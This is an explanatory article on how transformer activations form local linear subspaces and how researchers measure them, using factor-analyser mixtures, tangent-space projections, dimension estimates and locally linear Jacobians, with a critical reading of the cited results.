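# Why gradient-based training may favour local linear subspaces in transformers

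## What a local linear subspace is, and what needs explaining

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. Researchers have found that the lists in trained networks are spread unevenly through the space of possible lists. Much of the information about a token seems to lie in flat, low-dimensional pieces of that space, and a given piece may describe only one region. Such a piece is called a local linear subspace. These subspaces appear during training without anyone coding them into the model, and it is unclear why gradient descent should produce them.

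### Vectors and subspaces

A vector is a list of d numbers. We can picture it as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow to that point from the origin, where every number is zero. A direction is an arrow whose length does not matter. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, two independent directions give a plane, and k independent directions give a flat k-dimensional sheet. The sheet stays flat when shifted away from the origin, and most local subspaces are shifted this way, centred on a typical point of their region.

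The dot product of a vector and a direction of length one measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Two directions are perpendicular when their dot product is zero, and moving along one then doesn't change how far a vector extends along the other. A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other.

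### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the view of the transformer on which much later work relies. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector from a lookup table. It then passes through a stack of blocks. A block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (a small ordinary neural network), which works on each position separately. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Leaving out the normalisation step, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives a rule for one block that amounts to

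h′ = h + A(h) + M(h + A(h)),

where h is the vector before the block, A is the attention update (which also depends on earlier tokens) and M is the MLP update. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head, one of several that run in parallel in an attention layer, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever a layer puts into a subspace stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and they are scarce relative to the number of neurons that share them. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions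 have added to the stream. It is natural to study directions and subspaces rather than individual coordinates, which have no special meaning because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same model.

Before a layer takes its input from the stream, it normalises the activation. The common RMSNorm computes

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε),

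where γ is a learned list of scaling factors, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean μ of the entries, and it adds a learned offset β at the end:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

with σ² the variance of the entries. Doubling h leaves either output unchanged, apart from the effect of ε.

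After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

### How training works

A language model of this kind learns to predict the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it, and that training tries to make this product large for real text. In practice, training reduces the loss, which has no term for directions or subspaces and is just the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next.

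Gradient descent reduces a model's loss in small steps. The loss L depends on the model's weights w, often billions of numbers, and its gradient ∇L(w) gives the rate at which the loss rises with each weight. Each step computes the gradient on a fresh batch of text and moves the weights in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size. Many settings of the weights would fit the same data equally well. The algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution among them is called its implicit bias. A regularity inside a trained model might therefore exist because every good solution requires it, or because gradient descent tends to reach solutions that have it when others would work just as well.

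### Three claims under one name

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually look for features with a linear probe. They collect activations h from French and other text, then fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive only for the French text. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the property, but not that the network recovers it that way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish these as questions about the formation and the use of a representation.

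Whether a representation appears linear also depends heavily on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99 per cent in a middle layer. Someone who had probed only for colour might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

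*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that "linear representation" names a family of claims about different mathematical objects. For example, a vector added to an activation to change a feature and a vector used to read that feature are both lists of d numbers, but stretching the space changes them in different ways. To explain what training does, it helps to distinguish three claims.

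Global linearity is the claim that a feature has the same direction everywhere in activation space. An activation is then a sum h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …, where each cᵢ is the fixed direction of a feature, each aᵢ is that feature's strength, and only a few of the aᵢ are nonzero. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" as a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art". The strong form of the hypothesis is that all features work this way, while the weak form is that only some do.

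Local linearity of the data is the claim that the activations near any given activation fill a flat, low-dimensional patch. Patches in different regions may be oriented differently.

Local linearity of the map means that a layer, or a run of layers, responds approximately linearly to small changes in its input. If the layers compute a function f, then f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ for a small change δ to the input h, where J (the Jacobian) is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at h. One method that Mackey and colleagues examine averages J over many inputs and uses the average in place of all the remaining layers.

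None of this makes the network as a whole linear. A commenter on the post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* proposed testing whether multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by k. The post's writer replied that the map from input to output is clearly non-linear, and that the claim was about features inside the network.

### A circle in a plane

A circle shows that some of the three claims can hold while others fail. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that activations for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Suppose a model stores the day as an angle θ, at the point (r cos θ, r sin θ). The whole circle fits in a plane, and Engels and colleagues call it linear in that broad sense. But global linearity, which requires one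 direction per feature, fails because no single direction gives the day. Along the horizontal axis, for instance, θ and −θ have the same coordinate.

The data are approximately linear only over a short arc of the circle. If the circle has radius r, a point at an angle φ from where the tangent line touches it lies r sin φ along the line and r(1 − cos φ) away from it. The ratio of the second distance to the first is tan(φ/2), which is about 5 per cent at 6 degrees, 27 per cent at 30 degrees and 100 per cent at 90 degrees. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart, which gives a ratio of 48 per cent, so the tangent line at Tuesday is a poor approximation even for Wednesday.

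Whether the map is locally linear depends on the next layer. A layer that multiplies these points by a matrix is exactly linear, however curved the data is. A layer that outputs "weekend" or "not weekend" is nearly constant along most of the circle but jumps at two places, and no linear approximation stays accurate across a jump.

The tangent space at a point on a smooth k-dimensional surface is the flat k-dimensional space parallel to the surface there. Mackey and colleagues use this to test whether a feature is straight. If a feature is a fixed direction c in varying amounts, its contribution to the activation and any change in that contribution both lie along c, so the contribution lies in its own tangent space. On a circle centred at the origin, the vector from the origin to a point is perpendicular to the tangent there, so its projection onto the tangent space is zero.

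They tested this on a small network with a 16-dimensional stream that had to add numbers modulo 53 and also reproduce a separate list of eight numbers. The network used two circles for the addition and straight directions for the copying. Keeping only the tangent part of the activations preserved the copying almost perfectly but reduced the addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part had the reverse effect. This toy network had enough dimensions to store everything at right angles, which a full-size model probably does not have.

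### Why flatness alone is cheap

Local linearity of the data is mostly unsurprising, because any smooth surface is as close to flat as we like over a small enough patch. On a curve with radius r, a patch that extends a distance s to each side deviates from its tangent by about s²/(2r), so halving the patch cuts the error to a quarter.

A small sample can also make data look flat. Any ten points lie in a flat set of at most nine dimensions, so the ten nearest neighbours of an activation in a 4,096-dimensional space would look like a low-dimensional patch even if the activations were pure noise. A measured patch is evidence of low-dimensional structure only if it holds many more points than it has dimensions. The measured dimension also depends on the method. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) describes linear methods as fitting one flat subspace to all the data,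 and non-linear methods as inferring the dimension from distances between neighbours. For the circle, linear methods give a dimension of two and non-linear methods give one.

Smoothness is not guaranteed either. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases about the time of day shift the activation towards the previous or next day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Activations from natural text formed seven clusters, with none in the arcs between them. When the researchers moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a steady pace, later activations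 barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. A curve fitted through the seven clusters has a tangent everywhere, but in the gaps the tangent describes only the fitted curve, because there are no data there.

To need explaining, the patches would have to be more than flat. They would have to cover a wide range of inputs, not just near-duplicates of one sentence, and have few dimensions compared with the residual stream. Later layers would also have to use them, so that moving an activation within a patch changes the output in the expected way.

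*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that comes close to meeting all three conditions. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, a task that requires some count of the characters so far. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation in this count. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95 per cent of the curve's variance in a six-dimensional subspace. Deleting the leading directions of this subspace raised the loss mainly where the next token was a line break. On one test prompt, replacing the activation's component in the subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Later layers therefore use a flat six-dimensional subspace that holds the whole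 range of counts along a curve.

A model does not always compute with the geometry that researchers see in its activations. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judges which of two numbers is larger. The activations for the numbers lay on a curved shape, but the comparison relied largely on single directions. Replacing the component along one of these directions with the component from another prompt was often enough to change the answer. Explaining why training produces curves would therefore not explain how this model uses them, at least on this task.

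### The hypothesis and the candidate causes

In the post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Vaintrob calls a weak form of the claim the "generalized Linear Representation Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a network's internal computation splits, at least locally, into many low-level features in distinct low-dimensional linear subspaces, and generally non-linear processing then acts on these features separately or in small groups. A feature can therefore be a circle or a twisting curve, as long as it stays within its own subspace. Vaintrob separately assumes that the data is smooth and that the map from layer to layer is nearly linear, and uses these assumptions to argue that parts of learning resemble many small linear regressions. Vaintrob's impression is that nearly all engineers believe some version of the hypothesis.

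Engels and colleagues give a related but more formal definition. They write an activation as h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each f is a short vector, each V is a matrix that maps it into the residual stream, and the resulting subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Each f must also be irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would therefore count as two features if they were independent, while the weekday circle counts as one. Each V stays the same wherever its feature is active, whereas Vaintrob's "locally" allows the split into subspaces to change from region to region. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) allows this too, by modelling activation space with mixtures of factor analysers.

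A hypothesis this weak is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues criticise the claim that some features are linear on these grounds, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". The generalised form has a similar problem, because enough subspaces with enough dimensions will fit anything. They propose specifying the model, layer, feature and data, and saying whether the claim is about how linear structure forms or how it is used. They also note that the theory they review covers only the final layer, just before the unembedding, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They consider it an open problem why this structure appears for some features and layers and not for others.

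There are six main candidate causes. The training objective may require the structure, since the unembedding uses only weighted sums of the final activation's components. The data may supply it, if the statistics of which words occur together already have few dimensions and the model reproduces them. The weight updates may create it, because each gradient step builds on directions already present in the activations and error signals. Limited capacity may favour it, if nearly perpendicular directions let a limited space hold many features with little interference. Normalisation may encourage it by removing an activation's overall length, which leaves the direction to carry the information. The architecture may make it easy to form, because it consists largely of matrices, additions and functions such as ReLU that are linear over wide ranges of input.

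*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* gives an early list of such causes, including the possibility that people notice the linear structure in networks and miss the rest. A linear probe, for example, can only detect linear structure. We therefore need to know how much of the activation space local linear subspaces describe before asking why training produces them.

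## Local subspaces measured in trained language models

The most direct way to look for flat patches is to fit them to a large sample of activations and measure the fit. Shafran and colleagues did this for the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using a mixture of factor analysers (MFA). MFA dates from the 1990s, but Shafran and colleagues believe they are the first to apply it to language models.

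### Fitting patches to activations

In an MFA, activations come from K overlapping regions. An activation x from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, and the columns of Wₖ are R directions in the residual stream. The vector z holds R numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, that measure how far x lies from the centre along each direction. The noise ε is independent in every coordinate. Each region is a cloud of points around a flat R-dimensional patch, with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the noise variances and is the same for all regions. Rotating the columns of Wₖ within the patch leaves Cₖ unchanged, so the data can determine the patch but not the axes inside it.

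Fitting the model means choosing the centres, directions and noise, along with each region's share πₖ of the data, to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues used gradient descent to reduce the average of −log Σₖ πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ), where N is the density of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. For the starting centres they used K-means, an algorithm that groups points around K centres. Once the model has been fitted, the probability that x came from region k is

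Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ).

They trained 12 MFAs, each on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The activations came from about one third and two thirds of the way through each model (layers 6 and 18 in Gemma, 8 and 22 in Llama). For each layer, they trained three MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, and gave each region ten dimensions.

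### What the regions contain

Some regions are narrow and hold a single word in varying contexts, such as "in" or "National", while others cover a broad theme, such as films or emotions. A region's centre gives the general topic, and the position within the region refines it. For example, moving an activation towards the centre of the "National" region makes words like "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely to come next. Moving it along one of the region's ten directions favours "League" and "Football", and moving it along another favours "Commission" and "Congress".

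As the number of regions increases, Gemma's regions become mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stay broad even at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning, and suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may be partly responsible. In both models, directions more often reflect syntax within narrow regions and meaning within broad ones.

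The language model GPT-5-mini assigned these labels. Three people agreed perfectly with each other and with GPT-5-mini about which of 29 sampled regions were broad and which were narrow. People agreed much less about syntax and meaning in a sample of 58 directions, averaging 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The split into broad and narrow regions is therefore better supported than the claim about what varies inside them.

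A concept can also extend over several regions. Among 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs, 61 per cent had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent had the same theme as all three. Happiness and surprise, for instance, have separate regions in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. One region may therefore be too small for a concept as broad as emotion, but *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, matches each concept to just one. It fits its own MFA with 9,000 regions and picks the region whose average probability Rₖ(x) rises most from text without the concept to text with it.

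### How much the ten directions capture

Shafran and colleagues also measured how accurately each MFA reconstructed 10 million new activations from Wikipedia. As a baseline, they replaced each activation with the nearest K-means centre. With the same number of regions, the baseline's squared error was 1.3 to 1.5 times the MFA's, so the ten directions remove roughly a quarter to a third of the error left by using only a centre.

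That is much more than chance, since ten random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream would capture about 0.24 per cent of variation spread evenly over all dimensions. But most of the variation within a region still lies outside its patch. Real activations also vary more in some directions than in others. If the same few directions dominate in every region, ten directions shared by all regions might capture nearly as much variation, and the comparison with K-means cannot rule this out.

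The main alternative to MFAs is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large list. An SAE uses the same list everywhere in the space, so it corresponds to global linearity. In Shafran and colleagues' measurements, SAEs reconstructed activations with lower error than MFAs at Gemma's layer 6 and Llama's layer 22. But every MFA did better at Llama's layer 8 (errors of 0.004 to 0.005, against 0.023), and the MFA with 32,000 regions did slightly better at Gemma's layer 18. The paper nevertheless states that SAEs always reconstruct activations better.

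They also found that interpretable parts made up 96 per cent of the reconstruction for MFAs and 29 per cent for SAEs, weighted by length. But they tested the two methods differently. For a position within an MFA patch, student annotators judged whether nearby activations had something in common that distant ones lacked, while for an SAE direction, a language model judged whether an existing description of it fitted the text. The gap may partly reflect the quality of those descriptions.

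### Whether the model uses the regions

A patch can fit well even if later layers do not use it. Shafran and colleagues tested whether later layers use patches on two tasks from a public benchmark, in which researchers swap part of an activation between prompts and check whether the answer changes as expected. In RAVEL, the swapped part should hold a single fact about a place, such as its continent, and in MCQA it should hold the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

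The table gives the accuracy of five methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most over the whole space. For PCA, SAEs and MFAs, a supervised step then selects which directions to swap. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) on its own applies this step to the raw coordinates, while distributed alignment search (DAS) uses supervision to learn the subspace itself.

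| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
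| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks, DBM on five, and DAS only on the two continent tasks. For this benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs, separate from the large ones described above, on the benchmark's own training prompts. They tried 25 to 250 regions of 10 to 50 dimensions and reported the best setting.

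Two further experiments tested which parts of the MFA mattered. On Gemma, using only the centres hardly changed the RAVEL scores but cut the MCQA score from 80 to 39 per cent. Variation within the patches therefore matters for finding the position of an answer but little for finding a continent. In the second experiment, a single factor analyser, which has one patch for the whole space, matched the mixture on RAVEL but scored only about 35 per cent on MCQA in both models.

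The single analyser may have failed on MCQA more because it was small than because it used one set of directions everywhere, so its failure is not clear evidence that the task needs local patches. It had only as many dimensions as one region of the mixture, while a mixture with 250 regions of 50 dimensions has far more directions to choose from. PCA also uses one set of directions everywhere, but it scored 77.9 per cent on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama.

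Subspaces that stay fixed across the whole space can also be useful. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) splits the residual stream of GPT-2 Small into perpendicular subspaces that are the same for every input. Swapping the activations in one subspace at a time between prompts had effects concentrated in a few subspaces, with an average concentration of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for a random split.

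Shafran and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a concept by moving an activation part of the way to a region's centre, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμₖ, where α is between 0 and 1. They generated text from the prompt "I think that" and had GPT-4o-mini rate its fluency and how well it matched the concept. The median score was roughly twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. Writing the concept into the prompt and using ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, both worked better than either method. Because the experiment moved activations only towards centres, it supports the division into regions but does not test the flat patches inside them.

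### Projecting an activation onto its tangent space

Mackey and colleagues examine whether the data around each activation is straight or curved. They write an activation as h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ, where the cⱼ are fixed directions and each pᵣ is a point on a curved shape. Projecting h onto the data's tangent space at h keeps the straight features, which vary along their own directions, and removes any pᵣ that lies on a circle centred at the origin.

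The split into tangent and perpendicular parts is only approximate. If the centre of a circle moves a distance s within its plane, a point on the circle can have a projection onto its tangent as long as s, so part of a curved feature leaks into the tangent part. The perpendicular part can also contain things that are not curved, because anything that all nearby activations share stays fixed as the input varies and so has no tangent direction. Mackey and colleagues found little leakage in tests on artificial helices. Measuring positions from the average activation instead of from zero also made little difference on LLaMA-3.2.

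They estimated the tangent space in two ways. In the first, called the pushforward, they found the directions in which an input token's embedding differs from those of its 128 nearest neighbours. They then used the Jacobian to calculate how small changes along these directions would alter the activation at a later layer. In the second, they applied PCA directly to an activation's nearest neighbours at that later layer.

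Their small network for addition and copying gave them a case with a known answer. The circles used for addition had 99.5 per cent of their variance in four dimensions, and the copying had 99.7 per cent in eight. The pushforward recovered this split almost perfectly, so the projections could separate the two tasks. The split also held in a 28-direction SAE they trained on the network, where six directions served the copying and 22 covered the circles. The share of each direction lying outside the tangent space predicted almost exactly how strongly it was related to the circles (R² = 0.9988).

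Nearest-neighbour PCA did less well even here. Two activations can be close together while containing different combinations of active features, and PCA then mixes directions from different surfaces into one tangent space. The same problem could affect any method that groups activations by distance, including MFAs, although Shafran and colleagues had far more data.

### Tangent spaces in larger models

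The true geometry is unknown for Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, so Mackey and colleagues measured how much recognisable content each part of an activation holds. They multiplied the part by the average Jacobian of the remaining layers, applied the unembedding, and recorded the rank of a token that ought to be present in the result, such as the intermediate result in an arithmetic problem or a suitable rhyme in a couplet. The table shows the median rank with the pushforward tangent space, averaged over six sets of such tests, where a lower number is better.

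| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 461.8 | 137.0 | 9,609.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251.3 | 169.5 | 528.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 23.9 | 19.4 | 278.5 |

On average, the tangent part ranks better than the whole activation, but the tests for unstated concepts, such as emotions and genres, dominate these averages because their ranks are often in the hundreds or thousands. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the projection removes noise. Without those tests, the tangent part still has a better average rank than the whole activation on Qwen (9.2 versus 22.6), but a worse one on OLMo (14.4 versus 9.3) and LLaMA (9.0 versus 5.8). The safer conclusion is that the tangent part keeps most of the content this method can read, and far more than the perpendicular part does.

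Arithmetic is an exception on OLMo. The intermediate result had a median rank of 7 in the whole activation, 26 in the tangent part and 3 in the perpendicular part. One would expect this if OLMo stores numbers along curves. On LLaMA both projections made the rank worse, and on Qwen the tangent part improved it from 35 to 6, so the three models may handle arithmetic differently.

The results also depend on the measuring tools. The average Jacobian is a single matrix per layer, so it can detect only what a fixed weighted sum can read, which may favour straight features. When Mackey and colleagues used the exact Jacobian for each input, the tangent part had a worse average rank than the whole activation in all three models. They also rescaled the space so that low-variance directions counted for more. On LLaMA, this worsened the tangent part's rank from 19.4 to 24.2 and improved the perpendicular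 part's from 278.5 to 86.7.

Nearest-neighbour PCA was again a problem. The sample came from only 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which sparsely cover a space with thousands of dimensions. On OLMo the resulting tangent space contained about 98 per cent of the activation's squared length, so projecting onto it barely changed the activation. It also overlapped little with the pushforward tangent space, scoring about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from random subspaces and 1 means that one space contains the other. The two estimates cannot both be accurate, and Mackey and colleagues suspect that the pushforward is poor on OLMo too.

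### Ten dimensions or several hundred

Shafran and colleagues set the large MFAs to ten dimensions rather than measuring how many each region needed. They chose ten to capture the main variation while keeping the computation for training manageable, and used it for every region, whether it covered a single word or a whole theme. Mackey and colleagues set no limit on the dimension of the pushforward tangent space and kept enough directions to capture 99 per cent of the variation. Their figures imply roughly 320 to 590 dimensions in Qwen, 110 to 470 in OLMo and 240 to 470 in LLaMA, or between 3 and 17 per cent of the stream's dimensions.

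The two results are compatible. A region may have ten strong directions and hundreds of weak ones, which would also explain why the MFA's patches miss most of the variation. The pushforward also includes every direction in which changes to the current token or the 15 before it could move the activation, even if those changes rarely occur in real text. Whether the patches are "low"-dimensional therefore depends on how much of the variation they must cover.

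Another approach estimates the dimension from the distances between neighbours. If points are scattered evenly over a flat k-dimensional patch, the number within a distance r grows as rᵏ. The chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than m times as far away as its nearest is then m⁻ᵏ. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting estimate for n points, known as TwoNN:

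k̂ = n / Σᵢ log(ρᵢ₂/ρᵢ₁),

where ρᵢ₁ and ρᵢ₂ are the distances from point i to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The median ratio of these distances is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. High dimensions are therefore hard to measure, because the estimate rests on very small differences between distances.

Many published estimates of local dimension are averages over a whole layer. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* notes that most linguistic studies give a single estimate for an entire dataset, layer or experimental condition. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the distances to each activation's 20 nearest neighbours but combines them into one number per layer. The result also depends on the averaging method. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes a common correction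 that averages the inverses of the local dimensions and then inverts the result. For two equally common regions with 5 and 20 dimensions, this gives 8 and the ordinary average gives 12.5, neither of which describes either region.

*Less is More* (2025) comes closer to a local measurement by applying TwoNN separately to the neighbourhood of each token's activation. The neighbourhood size sets the scale of the measurement. The dimension estimates are sensitive to this size and to the sample size, but are stable within a reasonable range of settings.

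In all six models that *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* examines, the dimension estimated for each whole layer starts at a moderate value and peaks in the middle layers. Experiments also tend to find the clearest linear structure in those layers, so having few dimensions does not by itself explain that structure.

### Would any flexible mixture find patches?

With enough regions, an MFA can fit a curve as closely as we like. If we divide a circle into eight equal arcs and replace each with a tangent line, the largest error is 7.6 per cent of the radius, and with 32 arcs it is 0.5 per cent. An MFA would therefore divide a curved arrangement, such as the circle of months, into flat patches whether or not the language model uses any patch as a unit.

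A surface's curvature is hard to detect from the distances between nearby points. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, use a standard formula for the straight-line distance t between two points a distance r apart along a surface: t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12, where κ is the square of the surface's curvature in that direction. On a circle of radius 1, κ is 1, and the straight line between two points half a radius apart along the arc is only about 1 per cent shorter than the arc. Bernas and colleagues argue that curvature is even harder to detect when most samples lie close to a centre. They also cite tests in which token embeddings often failed to fit a single smooth surface, so they assume only that activations with similar meanings lie near one or a few smooth surfaces.

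The same argument does not easily apply to surfaces with many dimensions. Dividing a ten-dimensional surface into n sections along each dimension requires n¹⁰ regions, so 32,000 regions allow fewer than three sections per dimension. If the surface curved strongly in every direction, patches that large would fit badly. A close fit would therefore be evidence against such curvature, but Shafran and colleagues found only a moderate fit.

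Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 reduced the MFAs' reconstruction error by 18 to 30 per cent, depending on the model and layer. Smaller patches would fit a curved surface more closely, but splitting a broad cluster into several tight ones would also reduce the error. A useful control would be to fit the same mixture to artificial data with the same overall covariance as the activations but no separate regions. If ten directions per region captured as much of the variation in that data, the patches would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

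### An exact matrix for one input

The shape of the data does not show whether the layers respond linearly to it. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used matrices to reproduce a model's entire computation for one input, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method works because the operations in many current transformers have the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input.

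RMSNorm, for example, divides x by a number calculated from x. The activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx) multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1. Attention calculates weights from its input and uses them to add up vectors that are linear in that input. Golden runs the model once, freezes all these factors at the values they took, and differentiates what remains. The result, called the detached Jacobian, is a matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token i. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the products gives the model's final activation, y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

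This accuracy doesn't show that the model is linear near the input. The function f(x) = x³ also has the form A(x)x, with A(x) = x². Freezing A at x = 2 gives a factor of 4, which produces the correct value there, 4 × 2 = 8. At x = 2.1 the same factor gives 8.4, but the true value is about 9.26. A good approximation near x = 2 uses the function's slope there, which is 12 and gives 8 + 12 × 0.1 = 9.2.

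Golden dropped "locally linear" from the title of the later version, and warns in both versions that the matrices hold only for the exact input used to compute them and would be extremely different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. That is reasonable for explaining one prediction, but whether the map is locally linear depends on how it behaves between those embeddings.

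Golden also found that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. RMSNorm's output does not depend on the length of its input vector, so its ordinary Jacobian multiplied by that input is zero, even though the output is not. The Jacobian can still correctly predict the effect of a small change, so this finding isn't evidence against local linearity.

The detached Jacobians have very low rank. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares of a matrix's singular values divided by the square of the largest. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The leading output directions often correspond to likely next words. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely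 low-dimensional subspaces.

A stable rank near 1 shows that one direction dominates, but the matrix may have many weaker ones. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.02 has a stable rank of 1.04. A rank-one matrix also always exists for a single input, because yxᵀ/(x·x) maps any nonzero input x exactly to any output y. Golden's matrices come from the model's own weights, so their low rank is a real property of the frozen computation, but each matrix belongs to a single input. Testing for local linearity requires moving an activation and comparing the actual change in the output with the change that the ordinary Jacobian predicts. Gupta and colleagues found that later layers respond mainly in the gaps between days on the weekday circle, so a linear approximation made at one day would fail well before the next.

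## The softmax output: gradient descent's bias or the readout's demand

The unembedding uses only weighted sums of the final activation's components, which could lead to linear structure in two ways. Gradient descent may favour such structure because of how it pushes the softmax towards the right probabilities. Or the unembedding may require linear structure, in which case any successful training method would produce it.

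### Concepts as differences between token vectors

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues for a bias in gradient descent. Its simplified model of text has m concepts, each either 0 or 1. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Each combination of the m values gives a different next token, so "king" and "queen" can differ only in gender.

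The model assigns a vector f(d) to each context d and a vector g(c) to each token c. In a transformer, f(d) is the final activation and g(c) is the token's row of the unembedding. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(f(d)·g(c)). Let Δ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ in one concept, such as g(queen) − g(king). Dividing one probability by the other cancels the softmax's denominator and gives

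log [p(queen | d) / p(king | d)] = f(d)·Δ.

Jiang and colleagues call a concept linear if Δ points in the same direction for every such pair, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".

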